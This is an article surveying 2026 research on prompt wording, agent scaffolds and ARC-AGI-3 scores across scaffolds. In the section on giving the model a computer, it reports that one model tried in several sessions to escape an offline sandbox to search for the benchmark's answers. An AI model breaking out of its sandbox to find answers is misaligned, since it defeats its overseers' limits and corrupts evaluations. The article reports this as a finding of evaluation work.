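Many popular prompting tips have never had much evidence behind them, and a group at the Wharton School has been testing some of them in a series of short reports. In the first, *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions 100 times under each of four prompts, for 19,800 runs per prompt and model. One prompt told the model how to format its answer, and another omitted that instruction. The other two opened with "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question". The design is worth attention because hardly anyone repeats a question 100 times, although both models are now old and neither is a reasoning model.

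The formatting instruction made the models more consistent, but there is little sign that it gave them access to answers they would otherwise have missed. Without it, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right on all 100 tries fell by 8.6 points, and the share for GPT-4o-mini fell by 12.1 points. The share that each model got right more than half the time barely changed. A test that asked each question only once could not have separated greater consistency from access to new answers. The pass mark also mattered more than any change in wording. GPT-4o's pass rate was 17.7 points higher when a majority of tries had to be correct than when all 100 did.

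Politeness made almost no difference overall, except in one of six comparisons, where GPT-4o-mini did 6.6 points better with "please" on the majority standard. On some individual questions, though, switching between the polite and the commanding prompt changed GPT-4o's accuracy by about 60 points, and which prompt did better varied by question. Meincke and colleagues picked out the largest gaps among 198 questions and didn't correct for having looked at so many, but gaps of that size over 100 tries are far too big to be chance. They found no explanation for these gaps.

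These effects are real but of little use to someone who wants a better answer, because nobody can tell beforehand which wording suits which question. A person or an automatic search could still raise the score by picking the better wording for each question after seeing the marks, but that improvement would depend on already having the correct answers.

### More reasoning for the same success

Wording can matter more with agents, because an instruction can change what the agent does over many steps. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) gave 24 programming tasks to six open reasoning models and Claude Sonnet 5, using 18 prompt variants. They marked the results with tests that the agents couldn't see. Their main analysis covers 4,644 runs. The table shows the effect of three common instructions on the open models, compared with a plain prompt for the same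 task.

| Added instruction | Reasoning tokens | What the extra reasoning contained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Develop several approaches, compare them, implement the best | 2.4 to 7.4 times as many | About three worked-out approaches that the agent then dropped |
| Think deeply | 1.6 to 2.2 times as many | More text, but typically no more hypotheses, evidence or checks |
| Be certain | 1.3 to 1.9 times as many | Repeated checks of facts already settled |

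None of the three raised the success rate. Repeating the task description word for word lengthened the prompt but left token use about the same, so the extra work came from what the instruction asked for, not the prompt's length. In the most extreme case of over-checking, an agent ran a test suite six more times after it had passed. The descriptions in the last column are less reliable than the token counts, because they come from an AI judge reading the models' visible reasoning, and different judge models often disagreed, though they agreed more on the dropped approaches and repeated checks.

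Weinberger and Hozez examined the request for several approaches most closely. Over 225 matched comparisons, agents succeeded 96.5% of the time with the plain prompt and 95.2% with the request. On the combinations of task and model that they had classed as hard, the request seemed to raise the success rate by 4.8 percentage points. When they used one set of runs to decide which combinations were hard and a different set to measure the effect, the classification didn't hold in the second set and the gain shrank to 0.4 points.

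A task can look hard because the plain prompt had an unlucky run on it, and almost any other prompt will look good compared with that run. People who tune prompts by studying the failures and retesting on them risk the same error, so an improvement of a few points on "the hard cases" is suspect until someone has measured it on fresh runs.

The study leaves open whether comparing approaches sometimes helps. Its tasks were small, involving fewer than four files each, and with success rates above 95% it could not have detected a benefit much below 3 points. Almost none of the tasks required choosing between different software designs, where a programmer would expect the comparison to help.

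### What has faded and what remains

Asking a model to reason step by step helps much less than it used to, because current models do so without being asked. Worked examples used to improve results reliably, but now their effect is mixed. There is less evidence on formatting. Epoch AI's comparison of prompt templates showed much smaller swings in results than those seen in 2023, but it covered only one multiple-choice test. Wording that changes how long a model works can still change the cost, and sometimes the result.

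Prompts also differ in how much information they give. *Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on bare requests, such as "Plan a vacation in Europe", and on fuller versions that added rules or a role, some context and the format wanted. The average quality score rose from 5.67 to 7.50 out of 8 with the fuller prompts. Coding gained most, rising from 4.67 with the bare request "Generate code for user input" to 7.83. When the model first asked the user one to three questions, the average was 6.67. Claude scored slightly higher that way than with the fuller prompt, while Grok scored hardly better than with the bare request and sometimes strayed from the task.

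The exact figures don't mean much, because the study is small and the people who ran the chatbots also scored the answers. The direction of the result is hardly surprising, since no model can keep to a budget that nobody has mentioned. A stronger model can only guess better, ask, or look for the information if it is accessible.

An agent can often look up requirements that the prompt leaves out, unless the prompt discourages it from looking. Weinberger and Hozez tried a prompt that told agents to make the smallest sufficient change and stop early. It did no harm on clearly specified tasks. On a task with an ambiguous description, agents with this prompt failed three out of five runs because they never opened the file that contained the requirements. Agents with the plain prompt failed none out of five. Ten runs are very few, but the cause of the failures is clear enough.

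When engineers raise a benchmark score by adding a fact the task left out, such as the file location in the script-writing task, they have mostly fixed the task.

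## What scaffolds and tools add to a model

Some scaffolds are little more than a loop that carries out the model's requests. Others have the same model plan the work, do it and judge the result, with a separate prompt for each step. Studies from 2026 disagree about how much the choice of scaffold matters. Starace measured a 28-point difference for Claude Opus 4.7, while another study found no reliable difference.

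### One question in a simple loop

One GAIA question asks which word the latest amendment deleted from a rule on Cornell Law School's website. To find the rule, an agent has to take the fifth set of federal rules in alphabetical order, find the article with "witnesses" in the most titles, and open that article's first rule.

The standard simple scaffold is a loop that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced in *ReAct* (short for "reasoning and acting"). In each round, the model writes a thought before it requests an action, and the scaffold adds the result, called an observation, to the prompt. If $c_t$ is the prompt at step $t$, then

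$$c_{t+1} = (c_t,\ \text{thought}_t,\ \text{action}_t,\ \text{observation}_t)$$

On the law question, the model might start by opening the site's list of federal rules. It would work out that the Federal Rules of Evidence come fifth and open their table of contents. It could easily go wrong here, because Article VI is headed "Witnesses", but Article VII has more rule titles containing that exact word. If the model counts the titles, it opens Rule 701, reads the notes on the latest amendment and submits the deleted word.

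The tools supply the facts, and the model selects where to look. The growing prompt is the agent's only memory, so if the model picks Article VI, the mistake stays in the prompt for every later step, and the agent recovers only if the model detects it. A long run can also outgrow the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. The scaffold then has to cut older text, which may include something the model still needs.

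Yao and colleagues saw some of these failures with Google's PaLM. They gave it commands to search Wikipedia for a page, look up a phrase on that page, and finish with an answer. They read 50 failed runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each draw on at least two Wikipedia passages. Reasoning errors, including loops in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions, caused 47% of the failures. Another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful. None came from invented facts, which caused 56% of failures when the model reasoned without tools.

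Access to Wikipedia didn't by itself raise PaLM's score on HotpotQA. PaLM got 27.4% of the questions right with ReAct, which let it search Wikipedia, and 29.4% with written reasoning alone. It scored highest, at 35.1%, when it tried ReAct first and used a vote over 21 chains of reasoning if it had no answer after seven steps. The vote alone scored 33.4%, so adding Wikipedia access raised the score by less than 2 points.

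ReAct had a much larger advantage in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, where it beat specially trained systems by 34 points with one or two worked examples in the prompt. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later found that ReAct's performance on such tasks came from how closely those examples resembled the test problems, not from interleaving thoughts with actions. It also found that even swapping in synonyms could disrupt that performance.

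### The same question with a planner and a rater

The planner-actor-rater scaffold that Starace tested on GAIA gives the model three roles. The planner reads the question and writes a short list of steps, but it has no tools and must not answer. The actor follows the list with a web search tool, a command line, Python and a text editor. The rater accepts the answer or rejects it with a reason, and rejected work goes back to the planner.

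Suppose the actor sees the heading "Witnesses", goes straight to Article VI and submits a word from the notes on Rule 601. The rater may flag that the question was about the titles, and the planner can then add a step to count them. The simple loop has no step that prompts the model to check its answer.

The rater doesn't have the right answer, though, and because it is the same model, it may well make the same mistake. The extra rounds also add text. Claude Haiku 4.5 overflowed its context window in two of its three attempts at this question with this scaffold, and most of the experiment's context overflows came from Haiku with the same scaffold.

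In Starace's other design, planner-then-executor, the model writes a detailed plan without tools and then hands it to an executor that has tools. This is the only handover, and starting the executor from a fresh prompt keeps the prompt short. But if the plan includes a mistaken step, such as "open Article VI", no rater will catch it, and the executor is told to follow the plan.

When the same model fills every role, these scaffolds use the same weights as the simple loop. They add computation, a fixed order of work and, in one case, a compulsory check, so any gain from them is fairly good evidence that the model already had the ability. Tools, by contrast, can do part of the task themselves.

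### A 29-point gap in 2025

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares a plain scaffold with the best public one on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of real software problems. The plain scaffold gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a command line, Python and a file editor, and stopped it after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. The model solved about 33% of the problems with the plain scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one.

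The comparison can't show what produced the 29 points. According to Pimpale and colleagues, the best scaffolds usually allowed more computation and relied on knowledge of the benchmark, for example by using separate prompts for finding the bug, writing a test and trying again. A model that already debugs in that order would gain little from those prompts.

Pimpale and colleagues extrapolated both lines and forecast that in January 2026 agents would score 54% in plain scaffolds and 87% in the best ones. They estimated that agents in plain scaffolds would reach 90% about two years after agents in the best ones. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the two forecasts for the same month were only 11 points apart, probably because fewer people had worked on scaffolds for it.

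### Three scaffolds and five models on GAIA

Starace's experiment was better controlled, with predictions and methods registered in advance. It covered 53 questions at GAIA's Level 1 and 86 at the harder Level 2. Each of the five models had three attempts per question in each of the three scaffolds. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at Level 2. The scores and the first gap exclude runs spoiled by a software fault, and the last column counts them as failures.

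| Model | Simple loop | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap between best and worst | Gap with faulty runs counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 51 | 24 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 74 | 71 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 84 | 82 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 75 | 86 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 78 | 82 | 6 | 6 |

(The gaps come from unrounded scores.)

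The fault affected only the Claude models, and only in the two scaffolds with a planner. Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that Anthropic's own software library couldn't read, which spoiled 314 runs. This happened after the evaluation software had removed earlier web addresses from a run's history, so the spoiled runs were probably longer than average, and perhaps harder. If so, leaving them out overstates the planner scaffolds' performance and counting them all as failures understates it, so the real gap for Opus is somewhere between 14 and 28 points.

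A more serious weakness is that the simple loop had different tools from the two planner scaffolds. It had a web browser instead of the search tool, and no text editor. The planner scaffolds had identical tools, and Opus's scores with them were within about a point of each other. Nearly all of its 28-point gap is therefore between the simple loop and the other two, and the search tool might account for much of it.

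With the tools held equal, Haiku did 26 points better in planner-actor-rater than in planner-then-executor, and Gemini did 11 points worse. For the other three models, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. So how a scaffold divides the work can matter a lot, but in this experiment it clearly mattered for only two of the five models.

Starace predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. At Level 1, the Claude models fit the prediction, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus after excluding the faulty runs. At Level 2, Opus had the largest gap. One explanation is that Opus had little room to improve at Level 1, where it already scored 83% in the simple loop. Another is that a poor scaffold wastes more of a strong model's ability when the task is hard. The experiment doesn't establish which is right.

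*Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks, also with mixed results. On one measure of success, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (a correlation of −0.73). On the share of tasks that earned full credit, average score and variation between harnesses were barely correlated (+0.16).

The reasoning modes were off because their costs had varied unpredictably in pilot runs. A model that plans in its own reasoning might gain less from a separate planner, so the results may not apply to current models as people normally use them.

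The planner scaffolds seemed better at recovering from errors. Among Level 2 attempts in which a tool call failed along the way, the agent still reached the right answer 38% of the time in the simple loop, 57% in planner-actor-rater and 51% in planner-then-executor, averaged over models. The 57%, however, includes a perfect record for Haiku that rests on a single attempt. Looking at the models with enough errors to compare gives a different picture:

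| Model | Simple loop | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 70 of 108 (65%) | 35 of 53 (66%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 of 21 (29%) | 5 of 17 (29%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 of 43 (28%) | 6 of 18 (33%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |

The rater made almost no difference here, although it ought to help most with recovery. The written plan may have helped, but the numbers are small and the scaffolds ran into different errors.

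### What the same accuracy costs

A scaffold also affects the price of an answer. The simple loop sends the whole history back to the model at every step. If each step adds $k$ tokens, then over $n$ steps the model reads about

$$k + 2k + \dots + nk = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens, and a run of 30 steps involves more than eight times as much reading as a run of 10. (Providers charge less for text they have stored from the previous step, which softens the effect.) At Level 2 of GAIA, Haiku made about 30 tool calls per attempt in the simple loop and processed 1.34 million tokens. With planner-then-executor it made about 4 calls and processed 0.29 million, although it also got fewer answers right. Across all the models, the cheapest combination at Level 2 was also the most accurate. Gemini with planner-then-executor cost $0.23 per correct answer, and Sonnet with planner-actor-rater cost $1.20.

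*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest public source of such figures, a leaderboard built from 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. The runs cost about $40,000. Before this, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of those models in the same scaffold, so most published comparisons between models were also comparisons between scaffolds.

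Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed a later version of these data, with 18 models, in *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?* (2026). Most benchmarks on the leaderboard have a specialist scaffold and a general-purpose one. In the strongest cases, the specialist scaffold matched the general one's accuracy at about one hundredth of the cost. The price of a given level of AI performance typically falls about tenfold a year, so this saving equals roughly two years of progress in models.

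They also reported that scaffolds explained more of the variation in results than models did. To reach this, they fitted a regression of the form

$$\log\frac{a}{1-a} = \alpha + \beta \log(\text{cost}) + \gamma_{\text{benchmark}} + \varepsilon$$

where $a$ is an agent's accuracy. The left-hand side stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so that going from 94% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. Cost and benchmark together gave an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.519, which means that they accounted for about half the variation. Gundlach and colleagues then added a term for each scaffold, took those terms out, and added a term for each model instead. The scaffold terms improved the fit more. The analysts built the regression up in steps because most of the scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, so a single regression could have credited a scaffold with what was really an easy benchmark.

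The regression compares agents at equal cost, and cost already reflects much of the difference between models. Claude Opus 4.1, for instance, cost 150 times as much per input token as Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model terms therefore capture only how much better or worse a model does than its price would suggest, so the regression doesn't show that choosing a scaffold matters more than choosing a model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did exceptionally well, but it appears in the data with Claude models, so part of its effect may come from those models.

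The findings also depend heavily on the baseline, a general-purpose scaffold in which the model has to write Python code for every action, even a web search. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that many of the other scaffolds would have looked far more impressive against a baseline without tools. A better baseline would presumably have made them look worse. Some of the specialist scaffolds may also be too specific to their benchmark to help elsewhere.

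The benefits also varied by benchmark. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data analysis tasks, the specialist scaffold made every model cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, the specialist scaffold improved some models and made others worse, more expensive or both.

### METR's null result

METR found almost no difference when it made a similar comparison in February 2026. It usually measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. Critics had suspected that METR was underestimating models by testing them in its own general scaffolds instead of products that companies had spent years improving.

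METR mainly uses two scaffolds, a ReAct loop and Triframe. In Triframe, an advisor suggests a strategy, then several copies of the model propose the next action, and other copies rate the proposals to select the best one. METR compared these scaffolds with Claude Code and with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Both products are basically loops, but they have much more elaborate prompts and use to-do lists. Codex also has a better file editor, and Claude Code can start extra copies of the model to search code or plan.

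| Model | Product | METR's scaffold | How often the product came out ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | ReAct | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Codex | Triframe | 14.5% |

The last column comes from bootstrapping, which means redrawing the data at random many times and recalculating the result each time. 50% means neither scaffold is ahead. The 14.5% favors Triframe, but not by enough to rule out chance.

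METR checked whether its test had been unfair to the products. It read runs in which they had done much worse than its own scaffolds, and rescored some correct answers that the marking program had rejected over stray spaces or line breaks. Raising Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the time horizon.

Some failures came from features that suit a product with a human user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, although there was no user. Opus in Claude Code once made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In a task with a limited number of queries, Opus used most of them in an automated script that did not print the results.

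A null result for two models doesn't prove that the scaffolds are equally good. METR thinks that small changes to the products' prompts could bring moderate gains, and that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might do better with it. But earlier trials with other Claude and OpenAI models had not shown major improvements either. A general advantage as large as the one in Starace's table would be hard to reconcile with all of these tests.

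### Why the results differ

The three findings are compatible because each compares a scaffold with a different alternative. METR's scaffolds evidently had what its tasks required, so subagents and to-do lists added little. The leaderboard's general scaffold made the model turn every action into code, and Starace's simple loop lacked the search tool the other two scaffolds had. Claude Code stands out on the leaderboard but not in METR's test. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may gain from developing Claude and Claude Code together. They may be right, but the advantage was too small to show up against a decent simple loop.

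*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, in the benchmark's standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. METR tested the same model and product, but here Claude Code was 9.5 points ahead. The results most likely differ because the two tests used different tasks and baseline scaffolds.

*The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a study of whether agents follow a bank's rules of conduct, shows most clearly how much a missing part of the scaffold can matter. The model qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a reviewer checked its work, but 82.1% when it could see the rules only by searching for them. The harness had no significant effect on another model, deepseek-v4.1-flash.

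Averages over several models can hide such differences. In the same study, the harnesses' pooled results across all four models ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1%. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that, across many benchmarks, the spread between models was 5.2 times as wide as the spread between harnesses. Its regression gives each harness a single effect for all models, so a harness that helps one model and hurts another by the same amount would appear to have no effect. The ratio also depends on which models are included, since adding a very weak one widens the spread between models without changing anything about the harnesses.

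In some cases the harness matters little. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, found average harness effects between −0.7 and +0.6 points, while the models' averages spanned 27.2 points. For seven of the nine models, the best and worst harness were at most 2.3 points apart, and differences of about a point were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The largest gap between harnesses was 5.3 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

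Random variation can also make a scaffold look important when it isn't. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer service tasks. GPT-4o's score fell from 67% with ordinary tool calls to 40% with ReAct, a difference of four tasks. But another combination of model and scaffold rose from 73% to 87%, a difference of two tasks, on an identical rerun. ReAct came last for all three models, which is better evidence of a real effect than the size of any one gap.

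Finally, the studies don't all measure the same thing. The leaderboard's hundredfold saving is in cost at equal accuracy, whereas METR compared the length of tasks each agent could complete and didn't report what the runs cost. Two scaffolds could easily tie on METR's measure but differ greatly in cost.

### Whether the ranking of models survives

If a change of scaffold raised or lowered all models' scores together, it would matter less to someone choosing between models. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) is sometimes taken as evidence that this happens. It covers eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, and finds that rankings are much more stable than scores when the scaffold changes.

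Ndzomga was testing whether a benchmark could be shortened. For each scaffold in turn, he set aside all the agents that used it and chose a subset of tasks from the results of the others. He then checked whether the subset put the set-aside agents in the same order as the full benchmark did. With the best way of choosing tasks for each benchmark, the rank correlation known as Kendall's $\tau$ was 0.80. The share of pairs in the right order is

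$$\frac{\tau + 1}{2} = \frac{0.80 + 1}{2} = 90\%$$

Predictions of the actual scores were much worse. They accounted for 65% of the variation between agents, compared with 90% when the other agents with the same scaffold stayed in the data.

This is useful for anyone who pays for benchmark runs, because tasks chosen with old scaffolds can still be used to rank agents in a new one. But each agent keeps its own scaffold throughout the study, so the results can't show whether a model would keep its rank if it were moved to a different scaffold.

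Gundlach and colleagues made that comparison. Between the two GAIA scaffolds on the leaderboard, $\tau$ was only 0.17, so two randomly chosen models had about a 58% chance of staying in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the order mostly stayed the same.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) also found that how similarly different scaffolds rank depends on the benchmark. Its measure of agreement between scaffolds, which is higher when their rankings are more similar, ranged from 0.151 for Online Mind2Web, a web browsing test, to 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research. These estimates are rough, and the one for Online Mind2Web could plausibly be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.577. The study also found that a new scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without changing its overall score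 much, so agents with equal scores may have quite different strengths.

In Starace's Level 2 results, Haiku came last and Sonnet fourth of the five models in all three scaffolds. GPT-5.5 came first in the simple loop, Opus in planner-actor-rater and Gemini in planner-then-executor. The margins at the top were mostly small, and Opus loses first place to GPT-5.5 if the faulty runs count as failures. With only five models this is weak evidence, but it fits the other studies: a new scaffold can easily reorder models that are a few points apart, but is much less likely to lift a weak model past a strong one.

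## One test, one model, very different scores: ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from the summer of 2026, has scored 13.3%, 38.3%, 73.7% and 95.4% on the same 25 puzzle games with no change to its weights. The games are part of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, where GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another. Much of the dispute over Astra's two scores is about what each scaffold let the model remember.

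### The games and the scoring rule

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded in 2024, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of games, in March 2026. Each game shows a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing moves until the player acts. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to try things, work out what counts as winning, and then plan. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge wouldn't help.

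The score compares the AI's number of actions with that of people who had never seen the game. As the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, ten members of the public tried each game. The baseline for a level, $h_l$, is the action count of roughly the middle finisher among those who completed it. If the AI takes $a_l$ actions, its score for the level, $S_l$, and for a game of $n$ levels, $E$, are

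$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2 \qquad\qquad E = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}$$

Later levels carry more weight, and an unfinished level scores zero. $E$ cannot exceed the weighted share of levels the AI finished. The benchmark score is the average of $E$ over all games.

Suppose a game has five levels with a baseline of 20 actions each. An agent takes 20 actions on each of the first two levels and 40 on each of the next two, and never finishes the fifth. Its level scores are 1, 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, so

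$$E = \frac{1(1) + 2(1) + 3(0.25) + 4(0.25) + 5(0)}{15} = \frac{4.75}{15} \approx 32\%$$

An agent that finishes all five levels but takes 40 actions on each scores only 25%, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the agent finished few levels. The squaring also magnifies modest differences near the top. An agent that finishes every level with 26% more actions than the baseline scores about 63%, so a scaffold that removed only those extra actions would add about 37 points.

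Only moves in the game count as actions. An agent can reason for as long as its budget allows, or write its own copy of the game and try thousands of moves in it, without losing any points.

The benchmark has 25 public games that anyone can play, 55 semi-private games that ARC Prize uses for its verified scores, and 55 fully private games for its competition. In April, *ARC-AGI-3* described the public games as deliberately easier. In its current testing policy, ARC Prize describes them as harder and expects models to score higher on the semi-private set. But in the official scaffold, Sol scored higher on the public games (13.3%) than on the semi-private ones (7.8%). Nobody can safely convert a score on one set into a score on the other.

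### What OpenAI changed in July

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 led on the semi-private games with 0.5%. Opus 4.8 reached 1.5% by June (ARC Prize, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). In July, Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. The Opus 5 score is for high reasoning effort only, because the testing window was short (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

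ARC Prize ran these tests in a minimal scaffold that it now calls the standard harness. The harness gives every model the same short prompt and no tools, and carries forward whatever the model writes in its replies.

Sol had already solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, so OpenAI staff read its attempts at these games and found two problems with its memory. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages.

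OpenAI reran the 25 public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the history, so the model doesn't have to work out the game again at each move. Compaction replaces an overlong history with a summary instead of cutting off its beginning. With both settings on, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about one sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI reports only the combined result, so each setting's separate contribution is unknown.

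The gain was roughly threefold. It would look fivefold against the official 7.8%, but that score comes from the semi-private games. The Decoder, a news site, also compared scores from different games when it reported that Sol's 38.3% beat Opus 5's 30.2%, and those two models had used different scaffolds as well.

### Giving the model a computer

The developer Jeremy Berman went further in August and gave Claude Opus 5 a computer to use while playing. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子*, describes his set-up as Claude Code, a command for making a move, and a log file of everything so far. The set-up had no elaborate prompt and no code written for ARC-AGI-3, and the computer was offline. Opus finished 24 of the 25 public games in a single pass and scored 96.2%, or 99.3% with two tries at each game. The run cost about $540.

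Opus wrote 269 programs, totaling almost 12,700 lines. In every game it wrote a program to read the grid, in 23 games it also wrote a search function, and in nine it wrote a working simulator. Berman had not asked for any of this. The programs also saved money, because the model could reuse a function without reasoning through each move again.

Berman then put Sol, running in Codex, through the same set-up. Sol scored 73.7% and used about three times as many actions as Opus. In seven of its 25 sessions, it tried to break out of the offline computer to look for answers, which Opus never did. Those attempts matter because solutions to the public games are easy to find online. ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on those games by repeating human players' moves.

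Other teams also came close to 100% on the public games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a scaffold that has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Schema scored 95.4% with Sol and 99.0% with two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. For both results, the team reran any game that scored below 80 with Fable 5 or with Sol at a higher reasoning effort, and kept the better score. Strands Agents, a general-purpose kit for building agents, reached 99.95% with an external log that the model could search.

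NVIDIA (2026) reported that its AVO system, used with Claude Opus 5, scored 100% on the public games and completed all 183 levels. AVO began as a coding agent for speeding up programs on graphics chips. It has persistent memory, tools for writing and running code, and a supervisor that can step in when progress stalls. For ARC-AGI-3, NVIDIA connected it to a new interface that followed the design principles of VISTA, an earlier agent for these games.

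NVIDIA presents the result as a rise from a 30% model baseline to 100%. The 30% comes from ARC Prize's run on the semi-private games and the 100% from NVIDIA's own run on the public ones, so the 70-point difference doesn't measure what AVO added. Sol's four scores are a better comparison because they all come from the public set.

| Sol's score on the public games | Source | What the scaffold contained |
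| --- | --- | --- |
| 13.3% | OpenAI | Official scaffold: past moves and short notes |
| 38.3% | OpenAI | Retained reasoning and compaction |
| 73.7% | 凤凰网, on Berman's test | Codex, an action command, a log file and the ability to run programs |
| 95.4% | Zeng and colleagues | Schema's procedure for modelling the game, with weak games rerun |

Even here, the runs differ in reasoning effort as well as scaffold. OpenAI ran Sol at its maximum setting, Berman used the setting below that, and Schema used both. Everyone involved could also study the games beforehand.

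### GPT-6 Astra with and without its earlier reasoning

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in two scaffolds, the standard harness and the provider adapter. The adapter uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and to compact long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
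| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

These are the best data on the question because the tester, the model and the games stay the same while the scaffold changes. The usual comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% mixes two effort levels. The gap between scaffolds is 36 points at maximum effort and 60 at medium effort.

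More reasoning effort steadily raised the score in the standard harness but made almost no difference in the adapter. Constantin points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. A model without access to its earlier reasoning may have to work the game out again at every move, so extra effort partly makes up for the lost memory. That would also explain why costs fall as effort rises, since a better-informed model needs fewer moves. On games that Astra solved in both scaffolds at the same effort, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

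ARC Prize reports a single run for each combination, so the differences among the adapter's scores, which range from 98.4% to 99.9%, may well be due to chance.

OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Many reports compared this with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. In that harness, Astra scored 62.7% on the same games. That is still a huge improvement in two months, and it did not come from the adapter.

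### The results at the end of the year

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% on ARC Prize's own test. It reached that score with the provider adapter and scored 70.3% in the standard harness. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the 100% result alongside users' complaints about the model. ARC Prize published its results for the year on 4 December, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports three leading models' scores from them. ARC Prize's policy is to run its own tests on the semi-private games.

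| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | none given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The competition for open systems has stricter conditions. Entries run offline on limited hardware, and the final ranking uses the fully private games. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. When awarding the mid-year prize, ARC Prize described the Tufa Labs entry at that stage as a small open model that played by writing and running Python.

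Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another leading entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. This leaderboard ranks entries during the competition and is separate from the final ranking. The agent, built on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, tests guesses about a game in short bursts of moves. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files that it can still use after the conversation outgrows the context window. Frieder did not train it on the test games, though one of his selected submissions switched after six hours to weights from additional reinforcement learning. He credits the score to many complementary choices, none of them decisive on its own.

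### A handicap removed, or an advantage added?

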